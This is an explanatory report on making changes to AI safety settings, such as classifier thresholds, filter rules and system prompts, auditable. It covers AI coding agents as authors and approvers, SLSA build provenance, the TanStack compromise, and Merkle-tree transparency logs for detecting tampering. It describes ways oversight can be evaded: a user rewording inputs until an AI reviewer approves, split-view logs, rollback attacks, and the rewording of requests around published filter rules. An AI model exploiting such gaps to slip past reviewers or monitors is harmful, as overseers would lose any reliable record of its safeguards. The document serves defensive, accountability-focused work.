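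Coding agents make it harder to tell how many people were involved in a change. Suppose Ana asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to raise the threshold. Copilot creates the change, and Ana approves it. The record shows two names, but only one person was involved. GitHub has addressed this problem for its own agent. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so somebody else has to approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to check such changes as thoroughly as any others.

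The rule works because the platform identifies Copilot as the author of the change. If Ana runs an agent on her own laptop and it uploads commits through her account, the record shows an ordinary change by Ana, and Ben's approval counts as usual. That is acceptable because Ben has still looked at the change. The danger is greater if Ben also lets an agent use his account, because the record will then show two people even if neither was involved. Giving each agent its own account and key would help, as would requiring a physical touch on a hardware key for every approval.

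AI agents can now also be reviewers. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole company or for single repositories, and can limit it to certain files. If somebody adds commits afterwards, GitHub cancels Copilot's approval as it would a person's.

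In a repository that requires one approval, this means Ana could write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without anyone else seeing it. That would not be two-person review under SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human. An AI reviewer doesn't fit SLSA's definition of a trusted robot well either. No single person should be able to influence such a robot, but Ana writes the description and files that Copilot reads, and she can reword them until it approves.

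An AI reviewer may still be useful alongside Ben. It doesn't get tired, and it could compare every new threshold with the test results before he sees the change. A company should exclude safety configuration files from those that Copilot may approve. An administrator can change the list of excluded files in a minute, so the company should record changes to it as carefully as changes to the thresholds.

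## What can build provenance prove about prompts, rules and thresholds?

Ben approves a commit, but the servers load a file that a release program has made from it. If the program reads the wrong branch, or somebody edits the file afterwards, the approved commit will still contain 0.95 while the servers block at 0.99. Build provenance is a signed statement that links the finished file to a commit and to the process that produced it. Engineers developed it for compiled programs, because it is hard to tell which source code went into them. Anyone can read the number in a threshold file, but can't tell from the number alone where it came from.

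### The parts of an in-toto attestation

SLSA recommends writing provenance as an in-toto attestation. in-toto is an open framework for making verifiable claims about how people produce software. An attestation includes the claim itself in a form that software can read, which an ordinary signature on a file does not. If the company only signed a file of thresholds, an auditor would have to ask whether the signature meant that the company had built the file, tested it or cleared it for release.

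It has four parts, one inside another:

1. The envelope contains the message, a label for the message's format, and one or more signatures. DevGuard, a software security project, compares it to an envelope around a letter.
2. The statement is the message. It ties a claim to particular files.
3. The subject is the part of the statement that identifies those files, each by its hash and, optionally, a name.
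4. The predicate is the claim about them. It has a stated type, such as build provenance or a test result, so that a program reading it knows which fields to expect.

If B is the file, H the hash function and k the signer's private key, then, leaving out the format label,

m = (H(B), type, predicate)

A = (m, Sign(k, m))

where A is the attestation. Changing one digit in B changes H(B), so the attestation no longer applies to the file.

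in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches files to statements purely by hash. Renaming a file with 0.99 in it to "approved-thresholds" therefore achieves nothing. But if a company's test service and its production service use identical files, an attestation about one also matches the other, whichever the signer had in mind.

A company can define its own type of predicate, such as one that records how many of the stored harmful requests a new threshold misses. Patchwork, a small tool for recording the work of AI coding agents, has a predicate for agent sessions and can write a statement for each commit, although the per-commit statements are off by default in version 0.6.9. SLSA (2023) describes policies that would check provenance alongside evidence of two-person review and successful tests.

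### The Build levels and whom to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the process that generates it, and SLSA's Build track grades that process. A build platform runs its users' scripts, but its control plane starts each build and, from Level 2 up, generates the provenance. Users should not be able to alter the control plane.

| Level | What the platform must do | Whom the auditor has to trust |
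|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everyone who could have touched the file |
| 1 | Generate provenance, which may be unsigned | Everyone who could have edited the file or its provenance |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted service and sign the provenance | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from users' scripts | The platform and its administrators |

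Level 1 is useful against honest mistakes, such as a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository. But if Ana wanted to change 0.95 to 0.99 in the finished file, she could also edit the provenance to match.

At Level 2 the signature prevents this, but she could still interfere during the build. For example, she might run an earlier build that leaves behind a doctored file, which the release build then uses. According to SLSA, this level should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, but an attack may be easy.

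Level 3 rules out the doctored file, because no build may influence another, even within the same project. But the release script can still change a threshold. If Ana's script replaces 0.95 with 0.99 while it packs the files, a Level 3 platform will run the script as written and sign accurate provenance for the result. The script therefore needs the same review as the thresholds.

On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

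Level 3 also doesn't protect against a malicious administrator of the platform. SLSA counts the people and organisations behind a platform as part of it, so if an AI company runs its own platform, an auditor who suspects the company learns little from a Level 3 label. The specification also explicitly excludes organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. Using an outside build service would provide better evidence. An independent assessment of the company's platform would too, because operators may otherwise assess their own platforms.

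### One bundle for the whole configuration

Configuration fits the Build track because SLSA counts any process that turns input files into output files as a build, even one that changes nothing. For Ana's threshold, the release could work like this:

1. The platform fetches the latest commit on the main branch directly from the repository.
2. A script gathers the prompt templates, filter rules and thresholds into a single file, the bundle.
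3. The script computes the bundle's hash and reports it to the control plane.
4. The control plane signs a statement containing the hash, the commit's identifier and a description of the process.

Putting all the settings in one bundle records which versions were deployed together, as well as each individual setting. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so an investigator would want to know which versions were live at the same time.

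Here is a shortened mock attestation for the release with 0.95. The hashes and names are made up, but the field names are SLSA's.

```
subject:
  name: safety-bundle.tar
  digest:
    sha256: 7c1e...40a9        (made up)
predicateType: SLSA provenance v1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType: bundle-safety-config-v2
    externalParameters:
      repository: example/safety-config
      ref: main
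    resolvedDependencies:
      gitCommit: e83b...17d2   (made up)
  runDetails:
    builder: example/config-builder
    metadata:
      startedOn: 3 March, 14:12:05 UTC
      finishedOn: 3 March, 14:12:09 UTC
signature: 5d90...c3f8         (made up)
```

If the builder can be trusted, it made this bundle on 3 March from commit e83b...17d2. The attestation doesn't contain the number 0.95, so the auditor has to obtain the bundle, confirm its hash and open it to find that number. The attestation doesn't contain Ana's or Ben's name either, but the commit's identifier leads to her signature and his approval. The times come from the platform's own clock, and SLSA makes them optional.

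The company could instead let engineers type the threshold into a form when they start a release. The number would then appear in the provenance as an external parameter, an input that users supply to a build. But everyone who checked the provenance would need to know which number to expect. SLSA advises keeping such values in files next to the source, so that checking the source also checks them.

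Because this release step only copies text, an auditor with access to the repository can repeat it. If the script always writes the files in the same order and with the same dates, the auditor's bundle will have the same hash as the company's. Many compiled programs are hard to reproduce this way. For this bundle, the check takes seconds and greatly reduces how much the auditor has to trust the builder, but the company must be willing to show the auditor its prompts and rules.

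### The check before deployment

Provenance prevents nothing unless somebody checks it. The safest place to do so is on each server, just before it loads a bundle. If the company checks bundles only when it puts them into storage, whoever administers the storage can swap one later. For Ana's bundle, the server would:

1. verify the signature with a public key that it already trusts;
2. compute the bundle's hash and compare it with the subject;
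3. confirm that the predicate is build provenance, that the builder is on its list, and that the list gives this builder a high enough Build level;
4. compare the repository, branch, build type and any other external parameters with the expected values, and reject parameters it doesn't recognise;
5. look up the approvals for the commit and check them against the review policy.

The first four steps follow SLSA's guidance. The fifth needs separate evidence, because build provenance doesn't cover review. A worked example from SLSA (2025) combines build provenance from GitHub Actions with a signed summary of the source's history, for which gittuf is the verifier. If any step fails, the server refuses the new bundle and keeps blocking at 0.80.

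These checks would not stop a rollback attack in which somebody resends the March bundle to the servers after the team has restored 0.80 in April. Each server should also refuse any bundle whose commit does not descend from the one it is using. Engineers who need to restore an earlier value quickly can put it in a new commit.

An attacker can also target the list of expected values. If Carla can add a second repository to it without review, she can release a bundle from that repository that passes every step. SLSA lists this threat and suggests two-party review for changes to the list. The company should also keep old versions of the list, since an auditor will need to know what the servers would have accepted on 3 March.

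A log of these checks would help date the change, because it could show that a server accepted the bundle at 14:40. It can't prove that the server then used the bundle. That would take evidence from the running machine, such as hardware attestation.

### One signed verdict for an auditor

An auditor reviewing a year of threshold changes would have to repeat these checks for every bundle, and the company would have to hand over all the supporting records. The auditor can instead rely on a verification summary attestation for each bundle, in which a verifier the auditor trusts checks the bundle and its attestations against a written policy and signs the result. The SLSA format is intended partly for producers who want to keep the details of their process confidential.

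For Ana's change, the summary would contain the bundle's hash, the verifier's identity, the policy, the result "PASSED" and the levels reached, perhaps Build Level 3 and Source Level 4. It would also name the location where the production servers fetch their bundles. This prevents the company from presenting a verdict about its test service as one about production, even if the two bundles are identical. The auditor verifies the signature and compares each item with what the audit requires.

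"PASSED" can mean very little on its own, because the verifier may apply a policy of its own choosing and mark the level as unevaluated. The summary then amounts to an ordinary signature. The policy's hash is recommended but not mandatory, and the list of attestations the verifier examined is optional. An auditor should insist on both, since the hash stops the company from quietly substituting a stricter policy later and the list lets the auditor pick a few verdicts at random and redo them from the original records.

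The choice of verifier matters more than the format. SLSA warns that a summary doesn't protect against a compromised verifier. If the company signs its own verdicts, the auditor still has to take the company's word for them. An outside firm could read the confidential prompts and rules, run the checks and publish only the result.

The verdict can also include facts that SLSA's levels don't cover. The format allows custom values, so a verifier could add one to indicate that the company had tested the threshold on the stored harmful requests. A newer edition of the specification has a section on such facts, which SLSA calls "verified properties".

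### Settings that bypass the release step

Some safety settings never go into a bundle, or change after they leave it. For example, Ana can edit a threshold on an administration page. No build runs, so no platform signs the change, and the last bundle's provenance stays valid while the servers use a different number. The company can fix this by having the page create a proposed commit that goes through review and release. SLSA similarly recommends that the build platform read a build's settings directly from version control, because a server can't verify the origin of values sent from somebody's computer.

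If 5,000 business customers can each choose a threshold, the provenance of the default bundle doesn't show which threshold applies to those who have overridden it. The company could produce 5,000 bundles, but it would be simpler to put a permitted range in one bundle, say 0.70 to 0.95, and have the servers reject any value outside it. SLSA's guidance accepts a range for a parameter if every value in it is safe. To check for missed harmful requests, the company needs to test only 0.95, because lowering the threshold can't let more requests through. An auditor investigating one conversation would still need a separate record of that customer's choice.

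Prompts that software assembles for each request are harder to cover with build provenance. The bundle can contain the template and the program that fills it in, but not the values, which arrive after the release. Provenance for templates alone would have missed the retired instructions in Grok's July incident, because they came from code upstream of the bot. Including the assembly code would have made the bundle more complete, provided the company knew about every program that added text.

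With automatic tuning, nobody proposes or approves the specific threshold. A program might adjust it every hour to keep false positives at 1% of harmless requests, and set it to 0.87 at noon. The company could treat each adjustment as a build, with the tuning program and the recent traffic as inputs. The provenance would then show which program set the threshold to 0.87, and Ben's approval would apply to the program and its limits. But even Level 3 requires only a best effort at listing the files and data that a build fetched. The company may also have to delete the traffic data for privacy reasons before an auditor can repeat the calculation.

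### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malware with genuine provenance in packages from TanStack, a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries. One of the libraries has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published on npm between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys from the computers that installed it. The security company Wiz blamed the attack on TeamPCP, the group that The Hacker News holds responsible for the breach at GitHub later that month.

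SLSA's analysis of the attack describes three weaknesses in sequence. One of the project's automated workflows ran an outsider's code with the project's own privileges. That code altered a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse, and the official release build loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then ran inside the release build, took the short-lived token that identified the build, and used it to sign and publish the packages, so the attacker did not need to forge a signature. The provenance named the correct builder, repository, workflow and branch.

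StepSecurity, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described the attestations in this attack as valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project agrees that they were cryptographically valid but disputes the level. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which doesn't require isolation. A Level 3 platform must prevent one build from altering another's cache and must keep the signing identity out of reach of the build's own code, so it would have blocked the attack.

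SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the dates support its position. In May 2023, three years before the attack, SLSA's blog described GitHub's recently announced npm provenance as Build Level 2. Version 1.2 of the specification, from November 2025, already included the rule against altering another build's cache.

SLSA also acknowledges that provenance records what happened in a build but can't establish that the result was what the producer intended. Level 3 wouldn't remove this limit. A check for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 packages. This attack began with a workflow that gave outsiders too many privileges, and SLSA doesn't assess workflows for that.

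A simpler check, an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, might have caught the attack. The two release runs involved both failed because a test step detected a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the malware. SLSA suggests this alert and estimates that it would have exposed the attack within minutes. A company could set the same alert for its configuration bundles.

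A similar attack on Ana's release could put 0.99 into the bundle while the provenance correctly named the commit with 0.95. SLSA recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. This is easier for a company than for TanStack's users, because its bundle is made of text files and an auditor can rebuild it on a laptop. After such an attack, the hashes of the rebuilt and released bundles would differ, whatever the platform's SLSA level. A rebuild would not catch the change if Ana had committed 0.99 herself and Ben had approved it without looking, because the hashes would match.

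### Signing and provenance at AI companies

OpenAI was among the victims of the TanStack malware. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them and gave macOS users until 12 June to update.

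OpenAI was already rolling out software that checks the provenance of new packages, along with a setting that rejects packages below a minimum age. The company said this configuration would have prevented the download, but the two devices didn't have it yet. The age limit would probably have helped more, since the package would have passed the usual kind of provenance check. OpenAI's account covers its apps and the packages it installs, and doesn't mention signing or provenance for system prompts, filter rules or thresholds.

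The same campaign also hit Guardrails AI's Python framework, which developers use to build safeguards that check the inputs and outputs of language models. An attacker released a malicious version at about 6 PM Pacific time on 11 May, and researchers identified it within roughly two hours, according to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). Gurucul, a security company, cites the project's explanation that somebody stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to get the secrets for publishing releases.

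Provenance might have worked better here than it did for TanStack. If the attacker used those secrets to upload the package directly, the package would have had no provenance from the project's build, and a customer who required that provenance would have rejected it. Checking the provenance of dependencies matters for Ana's threshold because a SLSA level applies to one file and not to the software that file depends on. Her bundle could reach Level 3 and contain the number Ben approved, but a doctored framework could still fail to apply that number.

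## How does a transparency log expose later tampering?

An ordinary audit log is a file or database table where software adds a line for each event. For Ana's change, the line might read "3 March, 14:40, threshold 0.80 to 0.95, author Ana, approver Ben". Carla, who administers the system, can open the table in April and change 0.95 to 0.85, and nothing in the table will look wrong. A transparency log lets anyone who saved a short summary of it in March detect that edit, even if they kept no copy of the entries.

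### From linked timestamps to trees

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a way to stop people from backdating records such as laboratory notebooks. A client sends a document's hash to a timestamping service, which returns a signed certificate containing a hash of the previous certificate. The service cannot later insert a document between two others without contradicting certificates its clients already hold. The paper also proposes having several unpredictably chosen people each sign the timestamp.

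Schneier and Kelsey (1998) applied a similar chain to logs on a machine that an intruder might capture. The machine computes a check value for each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys and forge the morning's entries, but can write anything from noon onwards.

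A hash chain is slow to check because proving that it contains an entry requires every link from that entry to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach therefore arranged the hashes in a tree. They calculated that a chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million events, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB.

Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring website certificates, uses almost the same tree. A browser accepts a bank's website as genuine because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. If the authority mistakenly gives an impostor a certificate for the same address, the bank may never see it. The system puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any that it didn't request. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the first version in 2013. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version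 2.0* that the logs don't prevent or detect false certificates by themselves, because interested parties have to look for them. They add that the mechanism would work for any kind of data, given rules about what the log accepts.

### Ana's entry in a tree of eight

Suppose the company logs eight changes to its safety configuration between January and May. Ana's change of 3 March is the third, and her restoration of 0.80 in April is the sixth. The log software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash is the root, written R₈ for a log of eight entries, and the whole structure is called a Merkle tree.

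```
                      R8
             /                  \
         h1-4                    h5-8
        /    \                  /    \
    h1-2      h3-4          h5-6      h7-8
    /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
  h1    h2  h3    h4      h5    h6  h7    h8
            |
       Ana's change
```

If H is the hash function, the lowest two levels above Ana's entry are

h₃ = H(0, entry₃)

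h₃₋₄ = H(1, h₃, h₄)

The 0 marks an entry and the 1 marks a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

To prove that the log contains Ana's change, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. This is the inclusion proof. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get h₃;
2. combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₋₄;
3. combines h₁₋₂ with h₃₋₄ to get h₁₋₄;
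4. combines h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈ and compares the result with R₈.

If the entry contained 0.85 instead of 0.95, the fourth step would produce a different root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The auditor doesn't see the other seven entries, but a plain hash can reveal a setting that is easy to guess, which is a problem if thresholds are confidential.

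An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the log now. In April the company could change 0.95 to 0.85, rebuild the tree and produce a valid proof for the new entry. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the new root with an old one.

### The consistency proof from four entries to eight

On 10 March, after the fourth entry, the auditor saved the root R₄, which is the same as h₁₋₄ in the diagram because the first four entries fill the left half of the tree. In May the company publishes R₈, and the auditor wants to know whether the first four entries have changed. The company sends a consistency proof, which here is one hash, h₅₋₈. The auditor computes H(1, R₄, h₅₋₈) and checks that it equals R₈.

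Now suppose that the company changed the third entry to 0.85 in April. The new value changes h₃, and with it h₃₋₄, h₁₋₄ and the root. If h′₁₋₄ and R′₈ are the new values, then

R′₈ = H(1, h′₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The auditor still has R₄. To satisfy the check, the company would have to find some x for which

H(1, R₄, x) = R′₈

The original h₅₋₈ fails the check. Since R₄ differs from h′₁₋₄, any substitute that passed would give two different inputs with the same hash, and the company can't find such a pair if the hash function is sound.

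The failed check doesn't identify which of the four entries changed. Ana could settle that if she had kept her own evidence from March: her entry, the hashes h₄ and h₁₋₂, and the root R₄ with the company's signature. Anyone could use these to confirm that the log once contained 0.95.

Consistency proofs are often longer than one hash. If the auditor had saved the root after the third entry, the proof would need four hashes, because the log later paired that entry with the fourth. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries. The auditor could run this check every day without reading any of the thresholds.

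### Signed checkpoints and split views

Log operators sign each root together with the number of entries, and sometimes the time. This signed summary is called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head in Certificate Transparency. Without the signature, the company could claim that the auditor had copied R₄ wrongly or invented it.

Like a hash chain, a transparency log depends on someone outside the company having a checkpoint. If only the company's staff read the log, the company can rebuild the tree in April and sign new checkpoints dated March, so the log is little better than the ordinary table at exposing tampering by the company. An automatic daily email with the latest checkpoint would take little effort to set up and would let the auditor detect later edits.

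Consistency checks would not stop the company from running two logs under one name. From 3 March, it could show the auditor a log in which the third entry is 0.85 and show its engineers one in which it is 0.95, which is called a split view. Each version grows normally and passes its own consistency checks. The company has to plan the deception in advance, because once the auditor has a checkpoint that covers the true entry, switching to the false one would fail a consistency check. It also has to keep the engineers and the auditor from ever comparing checkpoints, because two checkpoints for the same number of entries would show different roots, both signed by the company.

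Laurie and colleagues leave this problem open. They write that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until somebody solves it. They mention "gossip", in which readers compare the checkpoints they have received, but don't specify how it should work. Gossip would be harder to organise for safety configuration than for web certificates. Browsers worldwide use certificate logs, whereas the readers of a safeguard log might be one auditor and eight engineers with confidentiality agreements.

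### Witnesses and outside anchors

A witness is an independent party that compares checkpoints on everybody's behalf. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how the witness receives a new checkpoint, verifies that it is consistent with the ones it signed before, and adds its own signature. The witness doesn't examine the entries, so it can't tell whether they are true. This is an advantage for confidential settings, because the company only has to send the witness hashes.

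Readers then accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures. To maintain a split view, the company needs q signatures on each version, so at least

2q − n

witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness would sign only one. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, the company needs one dishonest witness. If readers require four signatures, it needs three. The stricter rule is also more fragile, since two witnesses going offline would be enough to stop readers from accepting new checkpoints.

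This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev reports that 15 trusted custodians run ArmoredWitness devices, which are small machines with open-source hardware and software. However, Google's TrustFabric team operates the whole network, and only that team's reputation backs it. An auditor who worries about pressure on the team or a mistake in its software should probably count the 15 devices as one witness.

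The company can also anchor its log by publishing checkpoints somewhere it can't alter them. Surety, founded by Haber and Stornetta, printed a hash in the New York Times every week, so anyone with an old newspaper could check it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare having no anchor with four kinds of anchor: signed summaries, a transparency log, a timestamping authority and a public blockchain. They conclude that only the blockchain lets the two sides avoid agreeing in advance on whom to trust. If the two sides already agree on an auditor, a log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Audits of safeguards will usually meet this condition, because auditors need an agreement with the company to see the settings.

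No anchor guarantees that the entries remain available. If the company loses its entries or refuses to disclose them, the auditor can prove that a log existed but can't read it.

### Alteration, deletion, omission and false entries

| Failure | In Ana's case | What an auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | In April, the company changes her entry to 0.85 | The change, by comparing a saved checkpoint that covers her entry |
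| Deletion | The company cuts the log back to its first two entries | The loss, but only if someone outside saw a checkpoint with three or more entries |
| Omission | Nobody logs her change | Nothing, because the log looks complete |
| False entry | On 3 March, the company logs 0.85 while the servers load 0.95 | Nothing from the log, which preserves 0.85 faithfully |

Under Certificate Transparency, a browser can refuse any certificate that comes without evidence of logging, so website owners have a strong reason to log theirs. Sigsum, a simpler log design, lets the signer send the proof of logging with the data, so the recipient can check it without contacting the log.

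The company could apply the same rule to its configuration. Each server would refuse a bundle unless it came with an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough witness signatures. An engineer who wanted the servers to use 0.95 would then have to log the change first. But the company also controls the software that makes this check and could remove it, so the auditor would need evidence of what the servers were running. (Apple puts a similar check on the user's own device, against its public log of server software.)

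The server should require proof that the entry is already in the log. Certificate logs first return a signed promise to add the certificate within a set period. Laurie and colleagues calculate that somebody could use a bad certificate for up to twice that period before it became available for audit. If the company's log worked this way with a 24-hour period, a new threshold could be live for two days before an auditor could see it.

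A strict rule would also make deployment depend on the log. Sigstore aims to keep its public log, Rekor, available 99.5% of the time, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. An engineer trying to lower a dangerous threshold shouldn't have to wait for an outage to end. The company could use a second log as a backup, or let engineers tighten a safeguard immediately and log the change within the hour.

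A log can't correct a false entry, but it prevents the company from later misrepresenting what it recorded. If the company logged 0.85 and the service's answers later show that it was blocking at 0.95, the company can't claim that it had recorded 0.95. Checkpoints also make backdating harder. Ana and Ben could still sign a new history in April and date it 3 March, but no witness would have signed a checkpoint for it in March.

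### Rekor and the witness network in 2026

A company could record configuration bundles in Rekor as well as signed commits. The log would contain each bundle's hash and signature but not the thresholds inside. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) announced a redesigned version that stores the log in tiles, which are static files containing fixed blocks of the tree or its entries. Ordinary web caches can serve these files, so the log costs less to run. Sigstore starts a new log at a new address every year and freezes the old one.

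Tiles also make it practical to read the whole log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says the company wanted to find entries made under its release process's identity that did not come from any of its releases. Such entries would point to a stolen key or login. With the first version of Rekor, the search ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so it could never finish. The second version lets a reader fetch 256 entries at a time, which NVIDIA says is roughly a hundred times faster. A company could run the same search to find changes that a thief had signed as Ana.

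The new version also lacks some features that would help an auditor. Sigstore removed the log's own signed timestamps, so a company that wants to prove its bundle existed on 3 March has to get a timestamp from a separate service. Sigstore also removed the search index, and it advises users to keep the inclusion proof they receive on upload, together with the file and its signature.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Sigstore expected the new version to become the default within months and mentioned a website for monitoring the log, then in development (Sigstore, 2026). It has since decided to keep the old version as the default "for the foreseeable future". Both the new version and the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers would force some users to update their software. Companies can still choose the new version, as NVIDIA has.

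Sigstore added support for witnesses soon after the redesign, and the 10 November 2025 entry in its *Releases* includes the line "Enable log witnessing". Independent operators still have to run the witnesses, and many of those now available are for testing. Google runs development and staging witnesses but is still preparing its production witness. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks offers a staging witness and a testing witness, and promises to support the testing one until December 2029. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs". These operators draw on shared lists of logs, so a company can apply once to reach several of them. For now, the company could use their signatures as extra evidence, but making urgent safety changes wait for them would be risky.

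Setting up a log has become fairly easy. Transparency.dev has announced that Tessera, Google's software library for tile-based logs, is ready for general use. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, used modern tools to add a transparency log to a central directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. He wanted to hold the directory's own operator accountable, which is also what an auditor of safeguards would want.

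### SCITT's common format for receipts

A common log format would save auditors from having to learn a different one for each AI company. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this problem called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. An issuer signs a statement about a product and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. The issuer can then send the statement and receipt to anyone who needs to check them.

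*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt's format. For Ana's change, the statement could contain the bundle's hash, Ben's approval and the release time. The server could then check the receipt before loading the bundle.

The IETF published both documents in June 2026. In late November, the working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed that a standard software interface to these services was with the editors and that another receipt format was due for a decision on 17 December. The list also included 39 related documents, many of them proposals for recording what AI agents do. One covers refusals by AI systems, and another would link software releases and agent actions to the decisions behind them. Most of the 39 are individual proposals that the group has not adopted,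 and none has a title about changes to filter rules or blocking thresholds.

### Two logs for tool calls and agent actions

Two research projects from 2026 built tamper-evident logs for AI systems and measured their overhead. The logs record a model's tool calls or an agent's actions, but not changes to safeguards, which happen far less often.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs requests models make through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The software turns each request into a manifest that contains the task, the tool, the permitted access, the applicable policy's identifier and a timestamp. It rejects manifests that break the policy or are too old. It signs each remaining manifest, checks the signature and adds the manifest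 to a log before the tool runs.

In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, a check took at most 9.4 milliseconds and the whole process added less than 5% to running time. The software rejected at least 98.7% of the invalid manifests in the four scenarios the researchers constructed. They also tested it with one component removed at a time. Without signatures, the share of invalid manifests that got through rose from 0.8% to 18.7%. Without the log, it rose only to 1.9%, but the completeness of the audit record fell from 99.5% to 42.3%. The log therefore mainly helped people investigate invalid manifests afterwards, rather than block them.

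In the tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, only about 80% of verifications succeeded, largely because news of revoked keys spread too slowly. That many failures would tempt engineers to switch off the check. The tests used synthetic requests, and the published list of settings still has the placeholder "specify actual value" in place of some numbers. Jamshidi and colleagues give two formulas for updating the log's root, one for a Merkle tree and one for a hash chain, but only the tree allows the short proofs they describe. Their analysis excludes insiders and malicious verification servers, so the design wouldn't settle a dispute in which the auditor suspects the company.

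Bindschaedler and colleagues address that kind of dispute more directly. Their recorder stores each agent action with the safety checks that applied to it, the version of the policy and any human approval. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every batch of, say, 100. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the recorder publishes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

on a public blockchain. Each published value depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

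The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry held that entry's hash. Adding Merkle trees exposed all ten. Neither method detected a forked log, the equivalent of a split view, because each version was valid on its own. The researchers detected every fork when they used the published values.

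Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates use measured amounts of computation but assumed prices. Safeguard changes are rare enough for a company to publish a value after each one. At the same prices, publishing the eight changes in Ana's log would cost about two cents on the cheaper network and $55 on Ethereum.

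An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, so Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal. An operator can also delay publication, and a dishonest one can rewrite a batch until its value is public. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, this window lasts 100 seconds. A batch of 100 safeguard changes might take months to fill, so the company should publish on a fixed schedule or after every change.

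## Can a company commit to confidential safeguards without publishing them?

If Ana's company posted every threshold to a public log, it could not quietly rewrite the entry for 3 March, but everyone would learn that requests scoring between 0.80 and 0.95 now get through. If it kept its settings private, it could show an auditor in April a different number from the one it used in March. A cryptographic commitment, which is unrelated to a Git commit, lets the company bind itself to the number in March without revealing it, then disclose it later, to just one person if necessary.

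### What publication gives away

A threshold alone is of limited use to people who can't see the classifier's scores, though those whose requests failed last week could infer from a rise from 0.80 to 0.95 that they should try again. A filter rule is more sensitive, since anyone who reads which phrases it matches can choose others. Prompts fall in between. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its page on that model's system prompt, contains the full prompt in English. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude, its chatbot, not to explain which cues led to a refusal on child-safety grounds, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". Anthropic was evidently willing to publish the general rule but didn't want the model to explain how it had applied it.

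A company has four main ways to handle this conflict, and can combine them.

| Method | What evaders learn | Can the company change its account of March in April? | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every published setting | Only if nobody kept a copy | The wording and every difference |
| Changelog in words | The subject of each change | Yes, and vague entries leave room to reinterpret them | That the company announced something |
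| Commitment | When and how often settings change | No, once an outsider has the commitment | Nothing until the company opens it |
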